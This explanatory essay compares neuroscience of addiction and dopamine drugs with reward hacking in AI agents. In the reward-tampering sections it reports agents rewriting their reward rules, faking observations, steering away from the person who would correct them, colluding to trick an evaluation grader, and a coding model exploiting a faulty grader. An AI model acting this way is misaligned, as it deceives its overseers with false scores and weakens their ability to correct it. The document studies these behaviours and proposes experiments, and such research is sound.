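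By Ainslie's test of whether a preference lasts, the stimulator had hijacked her, because her wish to be rid of it kept coming back. She also altered the equipment, which no rat in Olds's laboratory did. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation. But this is one patient, and her electrode was in a region that relays sensations from the body, not among the dopamine neurons. The current raised energy use in both halves of her brain, so it may have reached the dopamine system indirectly. Nobody can tell from the case report whether that is why she kept turning the dial.

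According to *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, two patients stimulated some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Wanting something and liking it can occur separately, and a theory of addiction mainly has to explain the wanting.

### A surge that learning cannot cancel

David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, started from the theory that dopamine carries the reward prediction error, which falls to zero once an animal fully predicts an ordinary reward. Cocaine, however, raises dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expected. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, added this effect to the formula for temporal-difference learning. In the notation used for the tone and the juice, and leaving aside a small difference in how he discounts rewards, his error is

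δ = max( r + γV(next state) − V(state) + D, D )

D is the dopamine surge that the drug causes directly. The formula adds D to the ordinary error, then takes the larger of that sum and D alone. The error therefore never falls below D, however well the animal predicts the drug.

Suppose a cue comes before a drug with an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge of 0.2. As in the earlier example, the learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, and the state after the reward is worth 0.

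| Trial | Value of the cue before | Ordinary error plus D | Error after applying the minimum | Value of the cue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.25 |

From the fourth trial on, each dose adds 0.1 to the cue's value. After 100 doses the value is 10.75, whereas the value of a cue for juice with the same ordinary reward would never exceed 1.

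Without the minimum, adding D to the ordinary error would make the cue's value settle at 1.2, where 1 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0, and the drug would act only as a slightly larger reward. Redish's theory of addiction therefore depends mainly on the assumption that the brain can't learn to subtract the surge.

The model explains why heavy users are harder to deter than beginners. An animal that has had few doses will give up the drug for a modest alternative, while an experienced one needs a much better one. In Redish's simulations, rising costs reduced the choice of natural rewards about twice as steeply as the choice of the drug. Treatment programmes that pay patients to stay off drugs should therefore work best early on. The model differs from the economists' theory of rational addiction, in which users weigh costs and benefits over time. According to Redish, that theory predicts that demand for drugs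 responds to price much as demand for natural rewards does, while his own predicts that the response weakens with use.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that value grows without limit, since the brain compensates for drugs in many ways. In one variant, every dose makes dopamine 1% less effective. With the numbers above, the cue's value would level off at just under 11, which is still far more than the drug's ordinary reward justifies.

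### Do drug cues escape blocking?

The model's most distinctive prediction is that blocking should not occur with drug cues. In blocking, a cue that already predicts the reward keeps an animal from learning about a second cue. With the drug in the table, the error never falls below 0.2, so a second cue would still gain at least 0.1 on every trial. A user would therefore go on associating the drug with new places, people and objects long after the old cues had become reliable.

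Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues showed in rats that artificial bursts of dopamine can overcome blocking. It is less clear that drugs do the same.

In 2007 Leigh Panlilio and colleagues ran the experiment with cocaine, and the rats showed ordinary blocking. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, argued that cocaine was the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine keeps released dopamine in place for longer, but it also makes dopamine neurons fire less. The prediction error is supposed to lie in brief bursts of firing, which nicotine strengthens, so the team repeated the test with nicotine. They used 134 rats, some of which received food instead.

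For ten days, half the rats in each group received a first cue together with the reward, and the others received the same cue at times unrelated to the reward. Over the next four days, all the rats also received a second cue, which always came with the reward. If blocking occurs, the rats whose first cue already predicted the reward should learn less about the second. The experimenters then gave the rats two levers, one of which switched on the second cue, and measured the share of presses on that lever. A share of 0.5 means no preference.

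With food, the share was 0.69 in rats free to learn about the second cue and 0.59 in rats whose first cue should have blocked it. With nicotine, the shares were 0.55 and 0.57. Jaffe and colleagues took the lack of a difference between the nicotine groups as support for Redish. But 0.55 is too close to 0.5 to show that even the nicotine rats free to learn about the second cue had done so, and without that learning the test can't show that blocking was absent. The statistical comparison between food and nicotine was also inconclusive (p = 0.08).

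The stronger-looking result comes from rats that had pressed most for the first cue. The seven such rats in the nicotine group had a share of 0.91 for the first cue and 0.74 for the second, a drop that was not statistically significant. The eight in the food group had a significant drop, from 0.92 to 0.66. With only seven rats, a drop has to be very consistent to reach significance, so this difference between the groups is a hint at best. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, counts it as exactly what his model predicted, and writes as if the same rats had shown blocking with food but not with nicotine, although each rat received only one of the two.

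### Most rats keep their heads

Other tests have also produced results that do not fit the model. Redish describes one by Marks and colleagues (2010), who trained rats to press two levers for equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the doses from the other. In the 2004 model any dose adds value, so the rats should have come to value the remaining lever more. If rats learn how much cocaine to expect, they should have valued it less.

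The prediction of two dopamine surges has better support. An experienced animal should have one surge at the cue, as with food, and another at the drug itself. Researchers have found both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, so they do not behave like the single signal in the formula. Limited evidence also suggests that the brain can partly cancel an artificial surge. In the experiment by Campbell and colleagues, stimulating the dopamine fibres released less dopamine when an odour cue came before the stimulation.

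A bigger problem is that D acts on every animal that takes the drug, while only a minority become addicted. Rats will press a lever many more times for a dose of cocaine than for a drink sweetened with saccharin, yet rats like these reliably picked saccharin when offered a direct choice. Redish suggests that pressing more and more for each dose engages a habit system, that choosing engages a planning system, and that the two value cocaine differently. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* gives a simpler explanation, that cocaine is a stimulant and makes rats press more. When the experimenters added a ten-minute pause after each reward to let this effect wear off, the maximum number of presses rats would make for cocaine fell to about the number they would make for sweet water, which the pause did not affect. This explanation seems more convincing than two systems, at least for this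 contradiction. Some rats still choose cocaine over saccharin, and the same animals will cross an electrified floor to get it. Redish's model probably describes these animals, if it describes any.

Many of the others seem to aim for a steady level, which is nearly the opposite of a value that rises forever. In a model by Tsibulsky and Norman (1999), a rat presses the lever when the cocaine in its body falls below a set point, much as a thermostat switches on the heating. If the dose gets smaller, the rat presses more often.

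Several theories explain tolerance and withdrawal by proposing that long-term drug use changes the set point. Tolerance means that the same dose has less effect than before, and withdrawal is the unpleasant state when the drug wears off. In the opponent-process theory of Solomon and Corbit (1974), each high triggers an opposing reaction in the body. With repeated use, the high shrinks and the opposing reaction grows, until the user takes the drug mainly to feel normal. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (Dezfouli et al., 2009) adds a related idea to Redish's formula. Its learner subtracts a threshold from every reward, and long-term drug use raises the threshold. Ordinary rewards then produce smaller prediction errors, and cocaine can show blocking, unlike in Redish's model.

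A study in *Neuron* fits the raised threshold fairly well. *How Cocaine Rewires Brain’s Reward System*, in Neuroscience News, reports that people with cocaine addiction had weaker prediction-error signals than other people because their brains responded less to the rewards they received, not because of their expectations. This does not refute Redish's theory, since the surge it describes occurs only when someone takes the drug. But an extra surge alone does not explain why other rewards fade.

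*Rethinking computational models of addiction* objects that models in this tradition may miss what addiction is like for the people who have it. Redish has moved some way towards that view. He now treats addiction as a symptom with several possible causes, only one of which is an inflated prediction error. For example, a teenager who smokes because he falsely believes it makes him attractive can have a normal dopamine system.

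### Rewriting the rule or faking the evidence

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), the standard analysis for machines, distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. If the cleaning robot changes its program to award a point for every millilitre instead of every ten, it has tampered with the function. If it makes the fluid meter spin, it has tampered with the inputs, because the rule is intact but receives false information. Pouring fluid down the drain is reward hacking without tampering, because the meter is accurate and the rule is the one the engineers wrote.

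Everitt and colleagues show both in a small grid world where an agent is supposed to bring diamonds, not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, the agent can walk onto tiles that set how much each object is worth. The agent that earns the most reward sets both values to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees. It covers its view with them, walks to the goal area and receives the reward for diamonds that don't exist.

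One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent judge every plan by the function it has now. An agent that currently values only diamonds gains nothing, by that standard, from a future in which rocks count too. Someone who refuses to try heroin for fear of what they would come to want reasons similarly. But such an agent may also protect a faulty reward function from its engineers. In the grid world, the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, and an agent that thinks ahead avoids the person who would correct it. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by making the agent plan as if its reward function would never change, so it has no reason to seek or resist a change. To deal with false inputs, they suggest basing reward on what the agent believes about the world, since an agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens can know that there is no diamond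 behind it.

In 2021 they wrote that most agents lacked the ability for serious tampering. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found that OpenAI agents worked together to trick the system that scored their evaluation into accepting cheats.

### A snake on drugs

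Behzadan and colleagues made an early attempt to apply Redish's theory directly to AI. They trained agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows by eating seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. On an 8-by-8 board, they added a "drug" fruit that gave more reward than a seed but made the snake grow much more, which made the rest of the game harder. In one experiment the fruit was worth 1.5 seeds and added four squares of length. In another it was worth six seeds and added eight squares.

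Agents in games with the drug ate slightly more fruit than seeds, though the difference was not significant, and scored lower than agents in a game where the fruit did nothing. Behzadan and colleagues read this as a bias towards quick rewards, but also say that better exploration could correct it. The agents may not have finished learning a harder game, in which case they made the same sort of mistake as GPT-5-mini with its arrow tile.

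More importantly, the experiment leaves out D, the term that keeps pushing up a drug's value in Redish's model. The fruit gives a larger ordinary reward, which the agent can learn to predict in full, so its value stops rising. Behzadan and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees addiction and say that the fruit worth six seeds meets it, but with their settings the condition requires a fruit worth more than 55 seeds. Their other condition requires the fruit to add more squares than it is worth in seeds, so a single bite would fill almost the whole board. The experiment shows that a tempting reward can coincide with bad play, but it doesn't test whether an artificial agent can become addicted in Redish's sense.

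### Where addiction and tampering part ways

The Snake experiment suggests a distinction between changing the reward function and changing the prediction error, and the term "wireheading" blurs it. Everitt and colleagues class electrodes and drugs as changes to the reward function. In Redish's model, though, the drug leaves the reward r alone and changes the prediction error δ, which the learner computes from r. If an agent rewrites its reward function to give 1,000 points for nothing, the value of doing so climbs to 1,000 and stops, because the agent can learn to expect 1,000 points. To copy the effect of Redish's drug, the agent would have to tamper with the training algorithm and add something to every error.

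These cases also differ in who acts on the signal and when. Experimenters implanted the electrodes in Olds's rats, which only had to press a lever. A drug user takes the drug, and the dose then changes the brain that chose to take it. An AI agent that raises its score during training is in much the same position, since the training algorithm strengthens whatever it did. But an evaluation score usually doesn't change the model, so an agent's decision to fake one has to come from earlier training or from its reasoning about the task.

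Machines may have more foresight than rats about taking control of their reward, although they differ less from people. A rat first presses the lever by accident, and a simple agent finds its first exploit the same way, but a language model can work out how a grader could fail before it has gained from the failure. People can plan too. As Redish notes, an addict who robs a shop for drug money isn't following a well-practised habit. Users rarely foresee how their own wants will change, though Portenoy's patient seems to have understood this when she asked for limits.

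Tolerance has no close counterpart in ordinary training. If every attempt at a task gets the top score, the error is zero and the score has arguably lost its effect, but the agent doesn't need a higher score to return to its earlier state. It will look for a higher score only if the scale is extended. Olds's rats are more like the agent in this respect, since many pressed at the same rate for months.

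Something like withdrawal could occur in an agent that compares each reward with a running average of past rewards, as the learner in Dezfouli's model does. After a long period of faked scores of 10, the average is 10, so an honest score of 1 registers as −9. Honest work would keep registering as worse than average until the average came down. The usual way of training language models on automatic checks avoids this effect because it takes the average over fresh attempts at the same task. Even where the effect did occur, it would be a number in an update rule, and it wouldn't by itself show that the agent felt anything like the misery of a person in withdrawal.

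Addiction and tampering both draw effort away from the real task, but ability does not necessarily decline. While the current was on, Portenoy's patient had worse verbal skills and weakness on the left side of her body, but her visual and spatial skills improved. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained on a faulty grader hacked less once the grader was accurate, so its cheating had not become permanent. However, an agent that tampers through most of its training gets little practice at the real task and might lose skills as a result. To find out, engineers would have to test the agent where tampering is impossible and compare it with its earlier versions.

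### A test with prices and cues

An experiment could test whether reward tampering by AI agents resembles drug use in more than name. It would measure how much effort or harm animals and machines accept before giving up the reward, both early in their experience with it and much later. It would also test whether a cue that already predicts the reward blocks learning about a new cue. The first measure alone would be ambiguous, since people would also endure almost anything to get oxygen.

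The table shows how to tell an animal of the kind Redish describes from an agent that has tampered with r. After 100 doses, the animal values the drug at more than 10, so it is no longer deterred by a penalty of 2, which would have stopped it after five doses. It also keeps learning about new cues. If an agent has instead tampered with r to get a reward of 1.2, the value stops rising at 1.2, a penalty of 2 deters it at any stage, and blocking is normal.

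In the animal experiment, researchers would give some rats nicotine and others food, with pauses long enough for any stimulant effect to wear off. They would use a separate test beforehand, such as willingness to cross an electrified floor, to identify likely addicts, and include enough of them to detect blocking. They would also need to check that the rats learn about the second cue when nothing blocks it, which Jaffe's nicotine rats did not clearly do.

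In the machine experiments, researchers would train agents in an environment where tampering earns reward, saving copies early and late in training. They would then train each copy further with a penalty for tampering, and find the smallest penalty that stops it. Practice makes any rewarded behaviour harder to stop, so a comparison group would need to practise an honest solution just as often for the same reward. For the blocking test, the agents would need two signals that tampering is possible, with the second added only after they had learned to rely on the first. Another group, with an artificial surge added to its prediction errors, would confirm that the measures can detect Redish's pattern in a machine.

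If the addicted rats and the tampering agents both became unusually insensitive to the effort a reward required, and neither showed blocking, that would be good evidence that they share a mechanism. If only the rats and the group with the artificial surge showed both effects, it would mean that drugs corrupt the learning process itself, while ordinary tampering only supplies it with a false reward. Engineers could then expect to correct a tampering agent by removing the false reward and training it further, but there would be no reason to expect the same treatment to work for an addict.

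## Compulsive behaviour in patients treated with dopamine drugs

Drug users choose to take the drug, so it is hard to separate the drug's effects from whatever led them to take it. People with Parkinson's disease instead take dopamine drugs to help them move. The disease kills dopamine neurons in the midbrain, which makes patients slow, stiff and often shaky. The main treatment is levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. Doctors also prescribe dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Agonists are somewhat weaker than levodopa, but according to *Impulse control and correlation to dopamine agonist serum concentrations*, starting with them may delay complications such as involuntary movements.

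Some of these patients develop an impulse control disorder, usually compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (Weintraub and Mamikonyan, 2019) describes a conscientious woman, "Ms. A", with no history of serious gambling. Four to six months after she started the dopamine agonist pramipexole, her occasional casino trips became longer and more frequent. Over the next two years her doctor quadrupled the dose, and she gambled away a million dollars. She also gained 40 pounds from eating junk food she no longer enjoyed. She knew she was doing harm but could not stop.

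Within two weeks of stopping pramipexole, she felt like herself again. A brief trial of ropinirole, another dopamine agonist, then brought back similar behaviour. This is only one patient, but the sequence resembles changing a learner's reward signal, restoring it, and then changing it again.

### How common the compulsions are

The most cited figures come from a 2010 study by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues, who interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found at least one of the four disorders in 13.6% of patients, with a rate of 17.1% among those on an agonist and 6.9% among the rest. Patients who took an agonist without levodopa had a rate of 14%, twice that of patients on levodopa alone. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes that a manufacturer supported the study, which gives little reason to suspect exaggeration.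 *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found almost the same rates in Luxembourg, 15.4% with an agonist and 6.9% without.

These figures count people who have a disorder at one point in time. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed patients for up to five years. They estimated that 51.5% of agonist users who had no disorder at the start would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4% of patients who never took an agonist. So few patients had avoided the drugs that the true figure for that second group could be anywhere from 5% to 30%. Higher agonist doses and longer treatment both raised the risk, but levodopa was not strongly linked to it.

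Doctors did not assign these patients to their drugs at random. They prefer agonists for younger patients, who are more prone to compulsions anyway. But two studies found no more compulsive symptoms in untreated Parkinson's patients than in healthy people, so the disease alone does not seem to be enough to cause them. The effect also appears in people without Parkinson's, such as patients who take agonists for pituitary tumours. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients*, which covers research up to June 2026, found that the drugs multiplied these patients' odds of an impulse-control disorder by 2.4. The increase was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour but uncertain for gambling and shopping.

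One explanation for the compulsions is that the dose suits one part of the brain but is too high for another. Early Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine mainly in the upper striatum, which helps to control movement. The lower striatum, which matters more for reward, is still fairly healthy, so a dose that restores movement may overstimulate it. Common dopamine agonists also act strongly on D3 receptors, which are concentrated in the lower striatum.

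### Learning from good and bad outcomes

Overstimulation could make a patient learn too much from wins or too little from losses. Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004), in *By Carrot or by Stick*, tested a prediction from a neural-network model of the striatum. In the model, a burst of dopamine after a good outcome strengthens a "Go" pathway through cells with D1 receptors, making the learner more likely to repeat the choice. A dip after a bad outcome strengthens a "NoGo" pathway through cells with D2 receptors. Untreated patients have too little dopamine for strong bursts, so they should learn poorly from good outcomes. Medication restores the bursts but keeps the receptors active during the dips, so treated patients should learn poorly from bad outcomes.

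Participants saw two Japanese characters at a time, chose one, and read "Correct!" or "Incorrect". In the easiest pair, character A was correct 80% of the time and B 20%. The splits in two other pairs were 70/30 and 60/40. Someone who picks A over B may have learned that A is good or that B is bad, so a final test put the characters in new pairs and gave no feedback. Choosing A in these new pairs showed learning from good outcomes, and avoiding B showed learning from bad ones.

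The analysis covered nine patients on medication, nine off it and eleven healthy people of similar age. As predicted, medicated patients were relatively better at choosing A and unmedicated patients at avoiding B (p = 0.04 for the combined pattern). Neither difference was significant on its own. Unmedicated patients were not significantly better than healthy people at avoiding B (p = 0.16), although later papers often describe them as better. The same combined pattern appeared in a different task with 17 medicated and eight unmedicated patients (p = 0.02).

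The size of the effect on gambling can be large even if the imbalance is modest. Suppose a slot machine wins the player 8 dollars one time in ten and otherwise takes 1 dollar, for an average loss of 10 cents. A learner with balanced updates comes to value a play at −0.10 and leaves. If medication halves the effect of bad surprises, the value V settles where

0.1 × (8 − V) = 0.5 × 0.9 × (V + 1)

which gives V = 0.64. The machine now seems worth playing. This is the same arithmetic that produces optimistic predictors in distributional learning. It explains gambling better than it explains binge eating, because a biscuit is a reliable reward and an imbalance between good and bad surprises hardly changes its value. The theory would have to count later regret or weight gain as the bad outcome that the patient fails to learn from.

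### Attempts to repeat the result

Other laboratories have reported some supporting evidence. *A network model of basal ganglia for understanding the roles of dopamine* describes an experiment in which Bódi and colleagues compared patients who had never taken medication with patients who had recently started. The untreated patients were more sensitive to punishment, and the treated ones learned better from reward.

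*Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson's disease* (Grogan, Tsivos and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments, each with 18 patients, that failed to find the effect. The third experiment copied the original task exactly, but it was a weak test because many participants barely learned the characters. The original study's criterion would have excluded 14 of the 36 patient sessions. The other two failures are harder to dismiss because those experiments used an easier version of the task, which patients learned well both on and off medication.

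*Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson's disease and its relationship with dopamine state* found only four studies that compared the same patients on and off medication in reinforcement learning tasks. Pooled, they showed no significant difference, but four studies are too few to rule one out. Results also depend heavily on the task. In *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration*, patients searched a grid for rewards, and those on levodopa earned far more than those off it. The unmedicated patients explored more deliberately, so they may have earned less because of how they chose rather than how well they learned.

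The original result is therefore plausible but fragile. It is also less direct evidence about compulsions than people tend to assume, because agonists carry most of the risk of compulsive behaviour, and only some of Frank's patients took one, in addition to the levodopa they all took.

### Changed learning or changed choices

If medication does make patients favour A, it could do so by changing what they learn from each outcome, or by making them give more weight to past gains when they choose, without changing their learning. Frank's patients were either on medication for both the learning and the test or off it for both, so we can't tell from the final test which of these happened.

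Grogan and colleagues review two experiments suggesting that medication affects patients' choices rather than their learning. In the first, some patients learned without medication, then took it before a test an hour later. Medication at the test made patients choose good options more often, but medication during learning changed neither their behaviour nor prediction-error signals in the striatum. In the second, patients learned which characters tended to produce which of two shapes, and only afterwards found out that one shape meant winning money and the other losing it. Medication at the test still biased their choices in the same way, although nobody had received a reward during learning.

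Other results favour the explanation that the drugs change learning. In *Dopaminergic medication impairs feedback-based stimulus-response learning but not response selection*, Vo, Hiebert and colleagues (2014) found that medication made people worse at learning from feedback which response to give to a stimulus, but not at selecting a response. In Frank's experiment, medicated patients were less likely to switch characters because of a single "Incorrect" during training. Weintraub and Mamikonyan also cite a brain-scanning study of patients with compulsions, in which agonists made the patients learn faster from gains and increased the prediction-error signal in their striatum.

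Medication may also affect memory. Grogan's patients remembered the characters better a day later if they had learned them on medication, at least when they were tested off medication.

The evidence that the drugs change choices rather than learning looks somewhat stronger for short laboratory tasks, because those experiments separated learning from testing. But a few hundred choices between written characters may be a poor guide to two years of gambling, and the scanning study examined the most relevant patients.

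A new drug may help show which part of Frank's model explains the compulsions. In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration approved tavapadon, which partly activates D1 and D5 receptors and largely spares D2 and D3. It is meant to control movement without the side effects of D2 and D3 stimulation (Ciccone, 2026, *FDA Approves Tavapadon for the Treatment of Parkinson Disease*). If compulsions arise because drugs stop D2 cells from detecting dips in dopamine, or because they overstimulate D3 receptors, patients on tavapadon should have few of them. If the cause is stronger learning from gains through D1 cells, tavapadon could be as risky as older agonists. Finding out will take time, since in one earlier study the median time from starting an agonist to developing a compulsion was 23 months.

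### What happens when the drug stops

The two explanations predict different outcomes when a patient stops taking the drug. If the drug only changes choices, the compulsion should end when the drug leaves the body. If it changes learning, the inflated value stays until new experience corrects it. In the slot-machine example, with a learning rate of 0.05 and balanced updates, the value would take about 39 plays to fall from 0.64 to zero, averaged over many players, though ten straight losses at the start would be enough. Someone who stayed away from casinos would keep the inflated value and could be tempted years later.

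Ms. A's recovery within two weeks looks more like changed choices. Most patients seem to recover more slowly. The American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018) reports that, of 30 people in Corvol's study who had a disorder and stopped their agonist, half no longer had the disorder after a year. A long delay suggests that something outlasts the drug's direct effect. This might be an inflated value, a habit, or the extra levodopa that many patients take in place of the agonist.

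Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues (2024), in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, report that 53.8% of their affected patients still had a disorder after an average of 4.4 years, and conclude that it is a chronic condition. However, doctors had decided to withdraw the agonist in only 19.2% of the affected group, so the disorder may have persisted in most of these patients because they were still taking the drug.

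Some patients who stop taking the drug get anxiety, panic attacks, pain and cravings for it, and Ms. A's movement problems have been worse since she stopped. The outlook is poorest for patients who compulsively overuse the medication, a separate condition that more closely resembles drug addiction. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* cites a study in which about half of these patients had symptoms until they died, even though their doctors gradually reduced the dose.

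A better test of persistence would follow patients week by week after their last dose and record how often they encountered the old temptation. If the behaviour persists because the drug changed what patients learned, those who still gamble and lose a few times should recover faster than those who avoid the casino. Doctors could not ethically send patients back to gamble, but they might be able to use a simulated slot machine that awards worthless points.

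### Artificial agents with clinical profiles

Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020) modelled several clinical conditions as artificial agents in *Unified Models of Human Behavioral Agents in Bandits, Contextual Bandits and RL*. Each agent keeps separate running estimates of gains and losses and adds them to choose an action. Four settings determine the weight of new gains, new losses, remembered gains and remembered losses. The "Parkinson's" agent gives new losses 100 times the normal weight. The "addiction" agent gives remembered gains more weight than remembered losses.

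The agents played the Iowa Gambling Task, in which two decks of cards offer large wins but lose money overall, and two offer small wins and make money overall. The "addiction" agent quickly learned what the decks were worth, but in the long run it kept choosing the decks with larger wins and even larger losses.

The "Parkinson's" setting achieved less. In 100 random two-choice games, one version of the agent beat standard algorithms about 50 times on average, and a version built on a different learning algorithm beat them about 24 times. Otherwise identical agents without the extra weight on losses did slightly better, with 51 and 28 wins.

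Lin and colleagues chose the settings by hand rather than from patients' data, and they say that naming an agent after a disorder does not mean it captures that disorder. Their "Parkinson's" agent corresponds to an unmedicated patient, and they include no medicated one. Multiplying losses by 100 changes the reward itself, whereas in Frank's account medication changes how much the learner updates after a given outcome. The games had no gap between what the score rewarded and what it was meant to reward, so the agents had no opportunity to hack it.

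### The same experiment in a machine

Researchers could adapt these agents to test whether an imbalance between positive and negative updates causes reward hacking. They would add a loophole that works like the slot machine, in which the grader usually detects the exploit and deducts points but occasionally awards a large score. The loophole has to lose points on average, because if it gained points on average, agents with balanced updates would also learn to use it and would keep using it after any treatment.

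One group of agents would train with balanced updates, a second with negative updates at half strength, and a third with positive updates at half strength. If the slot-machine arithmetic is right, only the agents with weakened negative updates should come to prefer the loophole.

The researchers would then stop all learning and test every agent twice, once with gains and losses weighted equally at the moment of choice and once with losses at half weight. This copies the design in which patients learn on or off medication and then take the test on or off it. Restoring equal weights will immediately end any hacking that comes only from the weighting at the test, but not hacking that comes from unbalanced training. The researchers could then resume training with balanced updates and count how many attempts it takes for the remaining hacking to disappear. Some agents should spend this period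 without access to the loophole. If they exploit it again when it returns, removing it only hid the problem.

In a version for language models, researchers would halve the updates from attempts that score below average. This also reduces the total amount of training, so a comparison group would need all its updates reduced to match. The researchers would measure hacking with tests not used in training, as Beigi and colleagues did. Their coding model hacked less after they corrected the grader. Here the grader would stay the same, so any recovery would have to come from restoring the balance between updates from above-average and below-average attempts.

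## Does a trained agent pursue reward itself?

Training by reward changes what a learner does, but the learner may not be pursuing the reward. A coding model that passes every test could be trying to satisfy the grader, trying to help the user, or repeating steps that worked before. All three produce the same code while the tests are good but different code once the grader is wrong or absent, so engineers need to know which kind of model they have. Psychologists faced much the same problem with rats.

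### What a lever-pressing rat is after

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar, then made some of them dislike the sugar by pairing it with illness away from the lever. Those rats pressed less than rats that still liked the sugar. The experiment, known as outcome devaluation, tested an assumption many psychologists had held for decades, that food simply strengthened a rat's tendency to press when it saw the lever.

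The lever delivers nothing during the test because getting food that now disgusts the rat would soon weaken even a habit of pressing. Without food, the rat can press less only by combining two separately learned facts, that the lever brings sugar and that sugar now disgusts it. Psychologists call such behaviour goal-directed. A habit is behaviour that continues whatever its result is worth, and *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes how extended practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit.

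Newer versions of the test use fullness instead of illness. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had worked for one flavour of a nutritional drink got 45 minutes with that flavour before one test and with another flavour before a second test. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other one. They drank about as much on both days, so a difference in how full they were can't explain the result. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers for two different foods. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other in a test where neither lever delivered anything. Rats that had received repeated doses of cocaine did the same, so cocaine had not turned their pressing into a habit.

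A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the reward is devalued doesn't necessarily have a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluation reduced pressing after 16 training sessions but not after 31, as expected. But rats with only two or eight sessions also kept pressing. When the experimenters added an unfamiliar lever, the rats with 31 sessions preferred the one they knew, while those with two or eight showed no clear preference. These less-trained rats had probably not yet learned what the original lever in particular did.

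Devaluation can show that the rat has a goal, but not whether the goal is the sugar or the reward. This limit matters more for AI than the previous one. A rat that stops pressing might have wanted the sugar or its brain's response to the sugar, and illness devalues both.

### Wanting without liking

The brain seems to handle wanting and liking separately, even though people usually want what they like. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) argued that dopamine produces wanting, not pleasure. Rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum would not feed themselves, yet they still licked their lips when sugar touched their tongues. Ms. A, the Parkinson's patient who ate junk food she no longer enjoyed, may be an example of wanting without liking. Berridge and Robinson also concluded that dopamine does not cause reward learning. That is harder to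 defend now that Steinberg, Campbell and their colleagues have made rats and mice learn by triggering dopamine directly.

Wanting changes with the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with the idea that a learned cue, such as the smell of a bakery, attracts a hungry person more than a full one. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested this in rats in 2013. Whenever a certain lever appeared, the rats got a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they learned to back away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium, which made them crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, even though they had not yet tasted salt while craving it.

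Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't explain this. Every experience with the lever had been bad, so its stored value should have stayed negative until the rats tasted salt again and found it good. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* proposes that the brain adjusts a cue's value to the body's current state at the moment the cue appears. The model also covers experiments in which amphetamine makes a cue for sugar more attractive without new learning.

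So an animal can reverse its behaviour without receiving any new reward. A language model with fixed weights might do something similar if new information changed what it expected from the grader. Such a change would be evidence only about wanting, because we can't tell whether a model likes anything by watching what it works for.

### The argument that reward is not the aim

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that AI researchers often confuse being trained by reward with wanting it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He doubts that reinforcement learning usually produces such agents.

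He argues that reward strengthens the thoughts that led a learner to it. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in your brain. Most of the thoughts that led you there were about your friends, the shop and the food, so you become more inclined to think about those things and act on them. A thought like "this will activate my reward circuits" gets stronger only if you were already having it.

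Suppose an engineer trains a robot to put rubbish in bins by pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations the robot was running when it found the rubbish and picked it up. Later, the robot works out what the button does. Pressing the button itself would make it more inclined to press buttons. A robot that cares about rubbish has no reason to want that, and has a reason to avoid it, because it would then spend its time pressing buttons instead of picking up rubbish. Turner suspects that people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason.

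Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that reliably comes with it, such as putting rubbish in bins. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but it did not produce animals that think about how many descendants they have. Some mathematical proofs guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it tries everything. Real learners never try most of the available actions, and a person who learned by trying everything would be bound to become a drug addict.

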